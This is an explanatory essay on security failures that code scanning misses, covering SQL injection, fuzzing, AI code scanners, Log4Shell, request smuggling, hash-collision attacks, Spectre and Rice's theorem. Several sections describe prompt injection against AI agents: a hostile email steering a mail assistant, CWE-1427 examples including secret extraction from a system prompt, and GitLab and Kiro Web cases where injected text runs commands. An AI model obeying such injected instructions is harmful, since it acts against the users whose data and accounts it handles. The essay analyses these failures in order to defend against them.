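# What Code Scanning Cannot Find: Security Failures That Appear Only Under Hostile or Unexpected Input

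## How software is searched for vulnerabilities, and how an AI agent differs from ordinary software

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a computer system break its security policy, the rules about who may read, change or stop what. Many vulnerabilities are faults in the source code that programmers write, such as a missing check, a block of memory one byte too short, or a line that passes a stranger's input to a component that executes it. Security teams search for such faults with tools, and by 2026 many of those tools are AI models. These tools find many faults, but a deployed system also takes in messages, files and web pages that did not exist when anyone examined the code. In an AI agent, which is a language model that acts through tools such as email or a command line, that incoming text can change what the system does next.

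### SQL injection: a fault with an address

SQL injection is the usual teaching case, and also a live problem: MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), a yearly ranking, puts it second. Most websites keep their data in a database and fetch it with queries in a language called SQL. Suppose that a shop has a page for looking up an account. The visitor types a name, and the program joins it to the rest of a query:

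`"SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`

The programmer meant the name as data, but the database receives a single string in which only punctuation marks where the data stops and the command resumes. If a customer is called O'Brien, the apostrophe closes the quotation early, the database tries to parse the rest of the name as SQL, and the query fails. An attacker can deliberately supply text in which the part after the apostrophe is valid SQL, and the database then executes it with the rights of the website's account. According to *CodeQL zero to hero part 1*, a tutorial from the code-hosting company GitHub, the attacker may get at sensitive data or even run programs on the server.

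Ghost, a system for publishing websites, had a similar flaw. One file built the sorting part of a database query by pasting in a parameter from the web request. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used them to find the flaw, and its *ANT-2026-69D8H6RP · tryghost/ghost* (2026) rates it critical because attackers could exploit it without logging in. By late May 2026, attackers had used it to plant malicious scripts, and researchers had counted more than 700 affected domains, including those of universities, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Ghost CMS Exploited to Inject Malicious Scripts* (2026).

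Finding such a line by hand is tedious, because a text search for the function that runs queries also returns every harmless use of it, along with comments and similar names. Whether a use is dangerous depends on where its input came from, which taint tracking determines without running the program. It needs a list of sources, the places where untrusted data enters, such as the parameters of a web request. It also needs a list of sinks, the functions where such data could do harm, such as the one that executes a query. The tool parses the code into a tree, uses the tree to work out the orders in which statements can run, and follows the data from each source.

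Data changes as it moves through a program. In the shop example, the visitor's name becomes part of a longer string, which is a new value, so an analysis that follows only unchanged values loses track of it. Taint tracking therefore treats anything the program derives from tainted data as tainted too. GitHub's *About data flow analysis* gives the example `y = x + 1`, where taint on `x` passes to `y`. If tainted data reaches a sink, the tool reports the path, unless the data first passes through a sanitiser, a function that makes the input harmless. Teams that write their own unusual sanitisers get false alarms until they tell the tool about them. The tool also cannot follow data from a source that nobody has listed.

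The repair is a parameterised query, also called a prepared statement. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder and passes the name separately:

`"SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE name = ?"`

The database now has the complete command before any data arrives, and treats whatever fills the placeholder as a value. O'Brien gets a balance, and an attacker's text is treated as a customer name to search for. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a foundation for web security, says the database will "always distinguish between code and data", whatever the user supplies. However, a placeholder can stand for a value but not for a table name or sort direction. For those, OWASP recommends checking the input against a list of permitted choices.

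The database system MySQL has offered prepared statements, which prevent SQL injection, since 2004, according to CISA and FBI's *FBI, H-ISAC TLP Clear Secure by Design Alert* (2024). The two US agencies issued the alert after attackers exploited SQL injection in a file-transfer product and affected thousands of organisations. A known fix can therefore go unused for twenty years. But the fault is in a line that a reviewer can identify, and once a programmer rewrites that line, the same hostile input no longer works.

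### Four ways of searching

**Rule-based static analysis** applies a set of rules to source code without running it. Its most powerful kind of rule for injection faults is taint tracking. Simpler rules need only the parsed tree, such as one that detects an application left in debug mode. The output is a list of alerts, each with a file, a line and, for taint rules, the path from source to sink. GitHub's CodeQL works this way. Running the same rules on the same code twice should produce the same alerts, which makes this kind of analysis easy to build into a release process.

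**Fuzzing** is a form of dynamic analysis, which means running a program on chosen inputs and watching for bad behaviour. A fuzzer usually starts with a few sample inputs and runs the program on millions of variations of them. Most modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches, keep the inputs that reach new code, and vary those further. The tester often compiles the program with extra checks that stop it at the first illegal use of memory. The fuzzer reports each input that makes the program crash or hang, and where in the code it happened. This is unusually good evidence, because anyone can run the input again. But a fuzzer needs a symptom it can detect, so it can miss a failure that causes no crash, such as an online shop sending one customer another customer's invoice.

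**Scanning a running web application** doesn't require source code. The tester gives the scanner a web address and often a login. The scanner follows links, fills in forms, sends altered values and checks the replies for signs of a flaw, such as a database error that appears only when a field contains an apostrophe. It reports the page, the field, and the suspicious request and reply. A developer then has to trace the problem to a line of code, but the scanner tests the application as its operators installed it, with the real server settings and any systems placed in front of it.

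**AI models that read whole repositories** (a project's code and its history) are the newest approach. *Use Claude Security* describes Anthropic's product Claude Security, which takes up to eight repositories at once. The model reads the code and writes a threat model, a description of who might attack the system and what they can reach. It then runs a first scan, which may last minutes or hours, and afterwards examines new changes as they arrive. The model reviews its own findings in several rounds before a user sees them. Each finding gives the file and line range, the severity, how an attacker would reach the fault, the conditions the attack requires, and how to fix the fault.

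Such a model can find flaws that lists of sources and sinks don't cover. One category in Anthropic's guide is the missing access check, where a request for an order returns someone else's order. The code calls no dangerous function, and each line may be correct on its own, so a reader has to understand that orders belong to customers to notice the fault. However, Anthropic states that two scans of the same code can return different results, because the model adapts its analysis on each run. In the documentation of a related plug-in, Anthropic advises teams to use it alongside static analysis, not in its place. The same page warns that a wrong statement in the notes a team supplies about its system can cause the scan to miss a vulnerability.

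GitHub's equivalent comes in two forms. One, announced in October in GitHub's *AI Scan for repositories in public preview* (2026), scans whole repositories. An AI agent explores the latest version of a project's main branch within a fixed time limit and concentrates on the code most likely to be at fault. Its alerts go into the same list as CodeQL's, and it skips whatever CodeQL has already reported. The other examines proposed changes in languages that CodeQL does not cover, such as PHP and shell scripts. According to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*, these findings are advisory and cannot block a change, and some may be false. GitHub also has a separate scan that looks for problems in applications built on AI models, which is a different task from using AI to scan code.

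### What AI scanning produced in 2026

Language models went from finding under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Anthropic (2026) also publishes a ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May 2026, the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to maintainers, who had patched 97, according to figures quoted in an Openwall mailing-list post (2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 across 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629. The models had produced 37,966 candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as all distinct crashes or hypotheses, counted before anyone sorts them. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376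 of these candidates and confirmed 6,009 as real.

How good this record is depends on which figure one uses. The 94% confirmation rate covers only the roughly one-sixth of candidates that the firms reviewed, and it includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly, without that outside check. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, harshly criticizes the whole effort in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and puts the number of fixes at 217. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, compares this with a further 4,866 findings that maintainers have received and the ledger does not mark as fixed. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, reconciles the two counts of fixes by explaining that 217 of the 629 patched flaws have the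 status "fixed" in the ledger. The count of 629 is the better measure of patches written.

Only about one report in eight has led to a patch, and some reports did not warrant one. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all of low severity, with nine still waiting. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* argues that a finding reduces risk only after maintainers accept it, merge and release a fix, and users install the release. These steps take people's time, and finding faults in code is no longer the slow step.

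### The parts of an agent

One example of an AI agent is a mail assistant that reads a user's incoming mail, searches the user's files, and can send messages in the user's name. A small ordinary program connects the assistant's five other parts, and that program may contain any of the faults described so far.

| Part | In the mail assistant | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Model: a trained network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training | Composes text and selects the next action | Often on a vendor's servers; the code contains only its name |
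| System prompt: the developer's standing instructions | Describes the job, and when to ask the user before sending | In the repository, as ordinary prose |
| Tools: functions that the model can call | Read mail, search files, send a message | In the repository, as code |
| Memory: notes from earlier sessions | The user's colleagues, habits and current projects | In a store that fills up after installation |
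| Retrieved content: text that the tools fetch during a task | Mails, attachments, passages from files | In the mailbox and on the disk |

Suppose the user asks the assistant to find out what Maria needs for tomorrow's meeting and send it to her. The program combines the system prompt, the notes in memory, a description of the tools and the request into one text, and passes it to the model. The model outputs a call to the mail tool. The program runs the tool, adds Maria's latest mail to the text, and passes it all to the model again. Maria wants the draft budget, so the model outputs a file search using words from her mail. The program adds the search results to the text and calls the model again. This time the model outputs a call to the sending tool, with a recipient, a short, polite message and an attachment. The program sends the message and calls the model one last time, and the model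 tells the user that the task is done.

The code provides three tools and a loop, with no rule that an email about a budget should lead to a search for budgets. The model determined the sequence of calls, the search terms, the choice of file and the address on the outgoing message, all of which depended on an email that arrived long after the developers had finished.

In the shop, the programmer fixed the command in advance, and the visitor could fill one slot in it. The mail assistant has no such fixed command, and Maria's words enter the same text as the developer's instructions. The program can label her words as mail, but the model may still follow them as instructions, whereas a database treats whatever fills a placeholder as data. When a model follows instructions in an email whose author has no authority to give them, the failure is known as prompt injection.

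A reviewer or a code scanner could find several kinds of flaw in the mail assistant's repository. The file search may build its queries by joining strings, the sending tool may lack a check on attachments, or a developer may have left a password in a settings file. But even for ordinary software, a repository is an incomplete record. CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, a think-tank assessment of an early version of Anthropic's scanner, notes that security failures often come from configuration, authentication, infrastructure and user behaviour, none of which a source-code tool can observe. Anthropic's guide to Claude Security asks customers to describe how they deploy their code and who can reach it, under the heading "Add what the code can't show". The mail assistant's repository also lacks the model's weights, the contents of the assistant's memory, and all the mail the user will receive.

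## What it means for a failure to exist only at run time

An email that arrives a year after a scanner examines the mail assistant's repository might get the assistant to send a private file to a stranger. This would be a run-time-only failure, meaning a security failure that depends on input or surroundings absent from the analysed code. The definition needs care, because almost any attack depends on input that isn't in the repository. The shop's SQL injection flaw does nothing until a visitor types an apostrophe, yet a scanner can report the faulty line before anyone visits. People who say "only at run time" may be making any of three claims, and each calls for a different remedy.

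People who say a failure exists only at run time may mean that the fault is in the code but hard to find there. If so, a reader with all the source code and unlimited time could identify the line that must change to stop the failure. Finding such a fault requires a better search, perhaps with a new rule or a more capable model.

When people say a failure exists only at run time, they may mean that it depends on something nobody analysed, such as the server's configuration, a model's weights, other people's data or the hardware. To test for this, an analyst can keep the analysed code unchanged and replace one of these other things. If the failure appears with one server or model but not with another, analysing the code alone cannot show whether the system is safe.

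Or they may mean that no specification rules the behaviour out. A specification is a statement of what the system must and must not do, precise enough to check. The test is to give the system's owners a full record of what happened and ask which requirement it broke. If they can cite only one that they wrote afterwards, even a tool with access to the full record would have had no rule for flagging the failure. Most of the cases below pass more than one of these tests.

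### Bugs, flaws and failures of interaction

Software security has older terms for part of this. In *How Flawed Is Microsoft?*, Gary McGraw (2006) calls a security defect a bug if a reviewer can find it by looking at code, such as a block of memory that is too short, and a flaw if it lies in the design. His example of a flaw is the Windows Metafile, an image format from the late 1980s. Its designers deliberately let an image contain code that runs while the computer decodes the picture, and attackers later used this to install spyware. The programmers had built the feature as designed, and the mistake was the decision to include it.

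McGraw estimates that bugs and flaws are about equally common. This is a practitioner's impression, not a count, and it depends on where one draws the line between them. McGraw's *Getting Past the Bug Parade* (2008) describes them as two ends of a spectrum. One participant on the Secure Coding mailing list objected that the two words are synonyms and that the real contrast is between implementation mistakes and design mistakes. The point about the words seems right, but the contrast is useful under either name.

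McGraw also argued in 2008 that scanning tools cannot automate the search for flaws, though he conceded that some of his company's custom rules found defects that looked like flaws. His argument is weaker now because he lists broken access control as a flaw, and AI models that read whole repositories look for missing access checks.

In an interaction failure, each part works as its makers intended, but the combination is unsafe. In a message to the same mailing list, McGraw (2011) came close to this idea by counting ambiguities in specifications as one kind of flaw. Two teams can each interpret an ambiguous sentence reasonably and write programs that behave differently. There may be no designer to blame, because nobody designed the combined system.

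These terms describe where the mistake lies, while the three claims about run time describe what a searcher lacked, so the terms and the claims don't correspond exactly. For example, a design flaw can be visible in the source, as the metafile feature was to anyone at Microsoft who read it with an attacker in mind.

### Log4Shell

Log4j is an open-source library that Java programs use to keep logs, or records of events. Logs often include text from strangers. For instance, a program that records failed logins may write down whatever name the visitor typed. In July 2013, a community member requested a new feature and supplied the code, according to the *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first report by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel on major cyber incidents. The feature used JNDI, a Java interface for looking up data or objects by name, including on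 other machines. The Log4j team reviewed and accepted the code.

Log4j treated certain expressions in a log message as requests for a lookup. It contacted the server named in the expression and replaced the expression with the result. According to Apache, the foundation behind Log4j, anyone who controls part of a log message can make the program load and run code from their own server when this substitution is switched on. An engineer at Alibaba reported the problem in November 2021, more than eight years after the feature was added. By then, thousands of other software packages contained Log4j. US government analysts gave the vulnerability, known as Log4Shell, the highest possible severity score.

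Log4Shell was mainly a hidden fault, and someone reading the code could have identified what to change. Some security teams that couldn't upgrade immediately deleted the file that performed the lookups. In McGraw's terms it was a flaw, because the code did what the person who requested it wanted. It also involved a missing specification, since nobody had stated that a stranger's text must never trigger a lookup.

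The Log4j developers told the Board that automated security testing would not have caught the problem, although an extensive audit might have. The Board concluded that a focused review by someone who understood the security implications of JNDI could have found it, but that the volunteers had no resources for one in 2013. In 2016, a talk at a large security conference publicly demonstrated how attackers could run code through JNDI lookups, but no one reported the flaw in Log4j for another five years.

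A lookup doesn't cause a crash, so fuzzers had no symptom to detect. Within about a week of the disclosure, the security company Code Intelligence had changed its fuzzer, Jazzer, to detect such flaws by reporting any lookup on a remote server. Google (2021) paid the company $25,000 for the work and began continuous fuzzing of Log4j in its free service for open-source projects. The developers were probably right about the automated tests of the time, but the obstacle was that no tool had been set up to report these lookups.

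### HTTP request smuggling

Many websites run on a chain of servers. A front server, such as a gateway that filters requests or a cache that keeps copies of pages, receives each request and passes it to an origin server, which produces the response. To save time, the front server may send many visitors' requests one after another over a single connection, so the two servers must agree on where each request ends. In HTTP/1.1, a widely used version of the web's protocol, the sender can either give the number of bytes in advance or split the content into chunks, each with its own length.

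In request smuggling, an attacker sends a malformed message that the front server and the origin server divide into requests differently. The origin server then processes a request that the front server did not detect and so did not check against its access rules. One visitor may also receive a response meant for another.

The HTTP/1.1 standards contain a formal grammar, but only senders have to follow it. With few exceptions, a receiver may interpret a malformed message in any way. In *The HTTP Garden*, Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues (2024) report substantial differences between nearly all pairs of programs that implement the protocol. In one of their examples, the standards require two characters at the end of certain lines, but many servers accept the second character alone. This is harmless unless the message also passes through a server that reads the lone character differently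 and forwards it unchanged. Kallus and colleagues knew of no such server, but they note that someone could write one. The existing servers would then become exploitable without any change to their code.

This strongly supports the claim that a part was missing. A team that scans only its own server can find departures from the standards, but it cannot tell which of them matter without knowing what other servers do. Tools can find the failures if they have access to both servers. The attack has been public since 2005, according to *HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks* (2025), and researchers have built several fuzzers for it. These use differential testing, which means they send the same input to programs meant to follow the same protocol and compare the results.

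Even a tool built for the purpose can miss faults. T-Reqs, an earlier fuzzer, examined only what front servers forwarded, so it could not detect faults in origin servers. The HTTP Garden records how both kinds of server treat a request. It discards differences that the standards permit or that other servers would clean up on the way, and a person examines the rest. Its developers used it to find over 100 bugs, 39 of which they judged exploitable. Maintainers had fixed 68 of the bugs by the time of the paper.

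Those fixes show that in many cases one of the two servers did have a bug, and its maintainers could identify the faulty line. *HTTP/1.1 Must Die* (Kettle, 2025) argues that the protocol is still at fault because it turns minor bugs into severe failures. In Kettle's view, six years of repairs to individual servers have shown that such repairs will never eliminate the threat, and websites should move to HTTP/2 or later. Kallus and colleagues think that support for HTTP/1.1 is unlikely to disappear soon. Maintainers may therefore be able to fix each known case by changing a line of code and still not know whether the next pairing of servers is safe.

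### Hash-collision attacks

Programs often store items in a hash table so that they can find them again quickly. The program applies a formula, the hash function, to each item's name to get a number, and puts the item in the bucket with that number. If the items spread evenly across the buckets, finding one takes about the same short time however many there are. If several land in the same bucket, the program must search them one by one.

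If all *n* items land in one bucket, the program compares each new item with all the earlier ones. That takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons in total, or about five billion for 100,000 items. This practically never happens by chance. With *b* buckets, the probability is (1/*b*)^(*n*−1), which is one in 10^27 for 1,000 buckets and only ten items. But *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) showed that an attacker who knows the hash function can work out in advance a set of names that all land in the same bucket.

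In a test of two versions of the programming language Perl that used different hash functions, each version took about two seconds to store roughly 100,000 names chosen to collide in the other. It took almost two hours to store a similar number chosen to collide in its own hash function. Bro, a system that watches networks for intruders, was dropping as much as 71% of its traffic after six minutes of an attack that needed less bandwidth than a dial-up modem provides. The web cache Squid slowed much less, taking 14.6 minutes under attack to do work that normally took 10.6.

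The hash table's contents stay correct throughout the attack, which works even in programming languages that rule out memory errors. A reader can identify the line to change, since a hash function that attackers cannot predict solves the problem. But the code will pass a test that checks only whether the table returns the right item. The specification lacks a limit on how much work hostile input can cause. One program in the study, a cache for internet addresses, already had such a limit and stopped searching a bucket after 100 entries.

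Once this class of vulnerability was known, a scanner could in principle trace untrusted input to a hash table and check which hash function the table uses. Crosby and Wallach mention a server with about four layers of code between the network and the table, and call tracing a path through them tedious. Taint tracking automates this kind of work. Yet the problem kept recurring. The security response team oCERT (2011) reported a "practically identical" vulnerability in Java, PHP, Python and several other systems. Python's fix was off by default at first, so whether a Python program remained vulnerable depended on a setting outside its code.

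Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-27209* (2025) describes how a new hash function brought the vulnerability back to Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers. Attackers could produce collisions without knowing the seed, a number that is supposed to make the hash results unpredictable. A scanner that checked only for a seed would have missed this problem. To find it, the scanner would have had to analyse the mathematics of the new function. Node.js' *March 2026 Security Releases* (2026) covers another case, in which text that looked like a whole number hashed to that number.

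### Spectre

A processor may wait several hundred clock cycles for a value from memory. To avoid standing idle, it guesses what the program will do next and executes those instructions early, which is called speculative execution. If the guess turns out wrong, the processor discards the results. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, found a way to extract secrets from the discarded work. Their example is this code, in which `x` is a number that a stranger supplies:

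`if (x < array1_size) y = array2[array1[x] * 256];`

The first half checks that `x` falls inside the first array, so the program never officially reads beyond the end. But an attacker can supply valid numbers until the processor predicts that the check will succeed, then supply one that is too large. While the processor waits for the array's size, it reads a byte from beyond the array and uses that byte to choose a location to read in the second array. When the check fails, the processor discards both results, but the data from the chosen location remains in the cache, a small, fast memory. By timing later reads, the attacker can work out which location was chosen, and therefore the secret byte. Kocher and colleagues read the entire memory of a test program this way.

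The check is correct, and it would be enough on a processor that did not speculate. Spectre is therefore the clearest of the four cases of a missing part. A specification was also missing, because the instruction set, which defines what a processor's instructions do, did not give hardware designers and programmers a common understanding of what a processor may leak. Kocher and colleagues list static analysis among the techniques whose assumptions Spectre violates, and they conclude that a sound solution requires changes to processors and instruction sets. In some cases programmers can add countermeasures for particular processors, so there may be a line of code to change, although the fault isn't in that line.

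Static analysis can still find code that is vulnerable to Spectre if it includes a model of the processor. *SoK: Practical Foundations for Software Spectre Defenses* (2021) discusses formal semantics, mathematical descriptions of what programs do, as a foundation for software defences. *Automatic Detection of Speculative Execution Combinations* (2022) cites several tools, including one that detects cache leaks by symbolic execution, which reasons about many possible inputs at once, and one that automatically removes speculative leaks from cryptographic code. Processors guess which path a program will take, but they also guess about data, such as whether two instructions refer to the same place in memory. A tool that models only guesses about the path will miss leaks caused by guesses about data.

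### The objection that everything is code

A sceptic could say that all four failures were in the code. Log4Shell and the hash functions plainly were. Request smuggling is in the code of two servers, and engineers describe processors in code too. Configuration and a model's weights are also files. If "code" is defined broadly enough to include all of these, "only at run time" just means that the analyst didn't read enough of it.

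Even prompt injection has an entry in the standard catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses. MITRE's *CWE-1427* classifies it as a form of command injection and places the weakness in how a product constructs its prompts, the text it gives to a model. In the entry's first example, a program pastes two catalogue numbers into a question for a chatbot, much as the shop pasted a name into a query. An attacker can add an instruction after a number. The suggested repair is a line of code that a reviewer could point to, a check that rejects anything except a catalogue number.

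Companies now file their own products' vulnerabilities under this entry. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2026) describes one in GitLab, a platform for storing and developing code. A logged-in user could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and potentially make it run commands in other users' names. GitLab fixed this by releasing new versions.

But much of the entry weakens the sceptic's argument. The check works in the first example because the program needs only a number, whereas the mail assistant has to accept any prose that people write. The second example is an agent that holds a secret in its system prompt. One proposed fix is to add instructions not to reveal the secret, but MITRE notes that confirming the dangerous behaviour is gone requires thorough testing and continuous monitoring. The entry lists dynamic analysis and design review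 as detection methods, but not static analysis. MITRE also advises developers to run each test several times, and to test again whenever they change the model or its weights. For indirect injection, where the instruction arrives in content that the model reads, MITRE warns that the root cause may be a different weakness.

A November 2026 record from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, shows why the weights matter. It describes a flaw in Kiro Web, an Amazon product in which AI agents write software. Kiro Web did not properly neutralise markup in the content it processed, so an attacker could supply text that ran commands in the user's hosted development environment once the agent repeated it to the user. According to the record, this affected only agents running specific models, and its five examples include DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Amazon had a fault in its own code to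 repair, but scanning that code alone could not have shown whether a given customer was at risk, because that also depended on which model the customer's agent was running.

It is therefore best to grant the sceptic's point and ask what a given tool had to analyse. No tool reads every server, setting, processor design and set of weights on which a system depends, together with all the text the system will ever receive. A failure is run-time-only relative to a particular analysis, and may no longer be if the analysis includes more of the system or its input. Researchers extended the analysis in this way for request smuggling by adding the second server, and for Spectre by adding a model of the processor. SQL injection is not run-time-only, because the shop's code is enough to show that some harmful input exists.

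Giving an analyst more material doesn't help if no specification makes the behaviour wrong, and a file of weights has no line that a reviewer could identify as the fault. The table below sorts failures by what an analyst would have needed to see to predict them.

| Failure class | Example | What the analyst would have needed to see | Why it was missed, or could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding bug | SQL injection in the shop | The source code, and which inputs come from strangers | Hidden fault |
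| Design flaw | Log4Shell | The source code, and the danger of lookups that a stranger's text can trigger | Hidden fault; missing specification |
| Excessive work on hostile input | Hash-collision attacks | The hash function, and a limit on running time | Missing specification; sometimes a hidden fault |
| Disagreement between parts | HTTP request smuggling | Both servers, and how each divides the same malformed message | Missing part; loose specification |
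| Unsafe configuration | Python's hash repair left switched off | The settings on the installed system | Missing part |
| Leak through hardware | Spectre | The program, and a model of the processor's guesses and cache | Missing part; missing specification |
| Prompt injection | A hostile email to the mail assistant | The prompts, the tools, the model's behaviour, the email, and a rule about whose instructions count | Missing part; often a missing specification |

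## Why neither reading nor running the code finds every failure

Scanners miss some failures because these depend on something the scanner was not given to analyse, such as a second server, the processor or a model's weights. But tools also miss faults when they have all the code, and more computing power only partly solves this. No algorithm can work out how every program will behave, and tests can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Even when a tool observes a failure, it needs some way to recognise that the behaviour was wrong.

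### Rice's theorem

In 1951, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs do when they run rather than how they are written, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. A simple search can tell whether a program's text contains the word `delete`, but by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it ever deletes a user's files.

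The proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program and input. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a program, D, that takes the text of any program and predicts whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if it is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, the prediction is wrong either way, so the algorithm cannot exist.

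Now suppose that a company sells a perfect scanner, which can tell for any program whether it ever deletes the user's files. A customer picks any program A and any input *i*, and writes this:

`run A on i, with no access to the user's files`

`delete the user's files`

The second line executes only if A stops. The customer gives these two lines to the scanner without running them. If the scanner reports that they delete files, A stops on *i*, and if it reports that they don't, A runs forever. The customer could do this for every program and input, which would solve the halting problem. Because solving the halting problem is impossible, the scanner cannot exist.

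The same argument works for any other property of behaviour. Suppose a program that runs forever and does nothing lacks the property. (If it has the property, the argument works for the opposite property instead.) We then replace the second line with a program B that has the property. The combined program behaves like B if A stops, and like the program that does nothing if A doesn't.

Strictly speaking, the theorem is about idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so an observer could in principle run it until it stops or returns to an earlier state. However, one gigabyte of memory has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, so this does not help in practice. The theorem also applies to more intelligent scanners, because an AI model that reads code is a program too.

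### Missed faults or false alarms

A tool that always gives an answer will therefore sometimes be wrong, but its designers can choose which kind of error to accept. A static analysis is sound if it accounts for everything the program could do, and so misses no fault of the kind it looks for. It is complete if every fault it reports is real. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a tool that flags every program is sound and one that flags none is complete.

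More realistically, suppose the shop's programmer wrote a complicated sanitiser for the customer's name, and the tool cannot determine whether it removes everything it should. A sound tool has to report the query, which is a false alarm if the sanitiser works, while a complete tool has to leave it out and so misses a vulnerability if the sanitiser doesn't work.

Smaragdakis (2016) pointed out in a talk that "sound" usually means the opposite in dynamic analysis of what it means in static analysis. In dynamic analysis, it usually describes a tool that warns only of true bugs. A buyer who reads that a product is sound should check which meaning the vendor intends.

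Bertrand Meyer argues in Communications of the ACM that missing an error generally does more damage than a false alarm, so designers who must give up one goal should give up completeness and accept some false alarms. That seems right for pacemaker software, but it is less clear for volunteers who maintain open-source software and have to read every report. The curl maintainers had rejected more than half of the AI-generated reports they received, and each rejection took time they could have spent on repairs.

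In practice, widely used tools are not sound either. Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) that they knew of no realistic whole-program analysis tool that did not deliberately ignore some possible behaviour. One example is `eval`, a JavaScript function that runs text as code. A sound tool would have to assume that the text could do anything, which would make its results too vague to use. Many tools therefore assume that `eval` does nothing, unless they can work out the text in advance.

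Java has a comparable feature called reflection, which lets a running program choose by name which code to call. According to Livshits and colleagues, an analysis that ignores reflection will probably leave out most of a large program such as the Eclipse programming environment. Java analysis tools also tend to assume that a program loads no new code while it runs. In Log4Shell, attackers exploited programs' ability to load new code.

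Livshits and colleagues call a tool "soundy" if it is sound apart from specific exceptions that experts know about. They defend such tools and say that some uses, including security analysis, can tolerate the exceptions. They object when researchers mention the exceptions only in passing, or not at all. Their defence is convincing for finding bugs, because a tool that finds 50 real faults is worth having even if it misses ten. But a report with no alarms is much weaker evidence that a program is secure than it appears, especially if the program heavily uses features the tool ignores.

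### How few inputs a test can try

Running a program avoids some of these difficulties, because the tester can watch what `eval` does instead of guessing. However, each run shows only what the program does with one input. As the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said around 1970, testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. Even a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and a computer testing a billion per second would need more than 580 years to try them all.

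Testing every possible input is far harder when the input is text. Language models process text as tokens, which are often whole short words or pieces of longer ones. With a vocabulary of 100,000 (10^5) tokens, there are (10^5)^100, or 10^500, different prompts that are exactly 100 tokens long, roughly the length of a short email. A tester who had tried a billion billion prompts per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them.

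These numbers make testing look more hopeless than it is, because a program handles most inputs in much the same way. If the shop's account page works for Smith, it will almost certainly work for Jones. Regehr discusses a 1996 paper in which Tony Hoare asked why software had become so reliable, although programmers had neither proved it correct nor tested more than an infinitesimal fraction of the paths through it. Hoare observed that incorrect programs had turned out to be a much less serious problem than predicted. This is reassuring about ordinary use but less so about security, because attackers look for the inputs that ordinary users never supply.

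Fuzzers take advantage of similarities between inputs by concentrating on those that reach new code. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured what a tester gains by adding machines. They ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. The programs included 25 with known vulnerabilities, each of which they fuzzed 20 times for six hours. They rescaled the timings instead of renting thousands of machines, counting whatever one machine found in an hour as what two would find in half an hour. This ignores the overhead of coordinating machines, so the real returns would be lower.

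Adding machines greatly reduced the time needed to find the same bugs. With 512 machines, finding the vulnerabilities that one machine had found in five hours and 40 minutes took less than a minute on average. But the number of additional vulnerabilities found in a fixed time grew only linearly as the number of machines grew exponentially. Finding one more bug in the same 24 hours might require twice as many machines, and the next one twice as many again.

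In a simple model of random testing, each input triggers a given bug with probability *p*, so the chance that *n* inputs all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The expected number of bugs found is the sum of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* over all the bugs. Suppose a program has one bug that appears on one input in a thousand, another on one in ten thousand, another on one in a hundred thousand, and so on, each ten times rarer than the last. After a million inputs, a tester has very probably found those three and has about a 63% chance of having found the one-in-a-million bug. To find about one more bug, the tester needs ten million inputs in total, nearly all of which will trigger only known bugs or none.

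The model doesn't account for how fuzzers learn from the code they reach, but Böhme and Falk saw much the same pattern with fuzzers that do. For some programs, the returns were even worse. With the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. One program, the document parser libxml2, departed from the pattern when its coverage suddenly began to rise faster. The rule therefore summarizes most of the measurements well but doesn't hold for every program.

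Böhme and Falk illustrate the consequences with a thought experiment about Google, which was then fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines. In it, these machines have stopped finding anything, and Google uses a hundred times as many for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker who then runs the same fuzzer for a month on 250 million machines, a hundred times as many as Google used, could expect to find at most five more. This favors defenders who can fuzz on a large scale, provided that attackers use the same method.

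A bug that one method misses can be easy to find with another. Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of its model Claude Mythos Preview included the example of a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many applications use to process video. Automated tests had executed the faulty line five million times without exposing the problem. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the frame belongs to, where the number 65,535 meant "no slice". Real videos use few slices per frame, but a file with enough of them would contain a slice with that number. FFmpeg would then mistake that slice for "no slice" and write outside the memory it was allowed to use.

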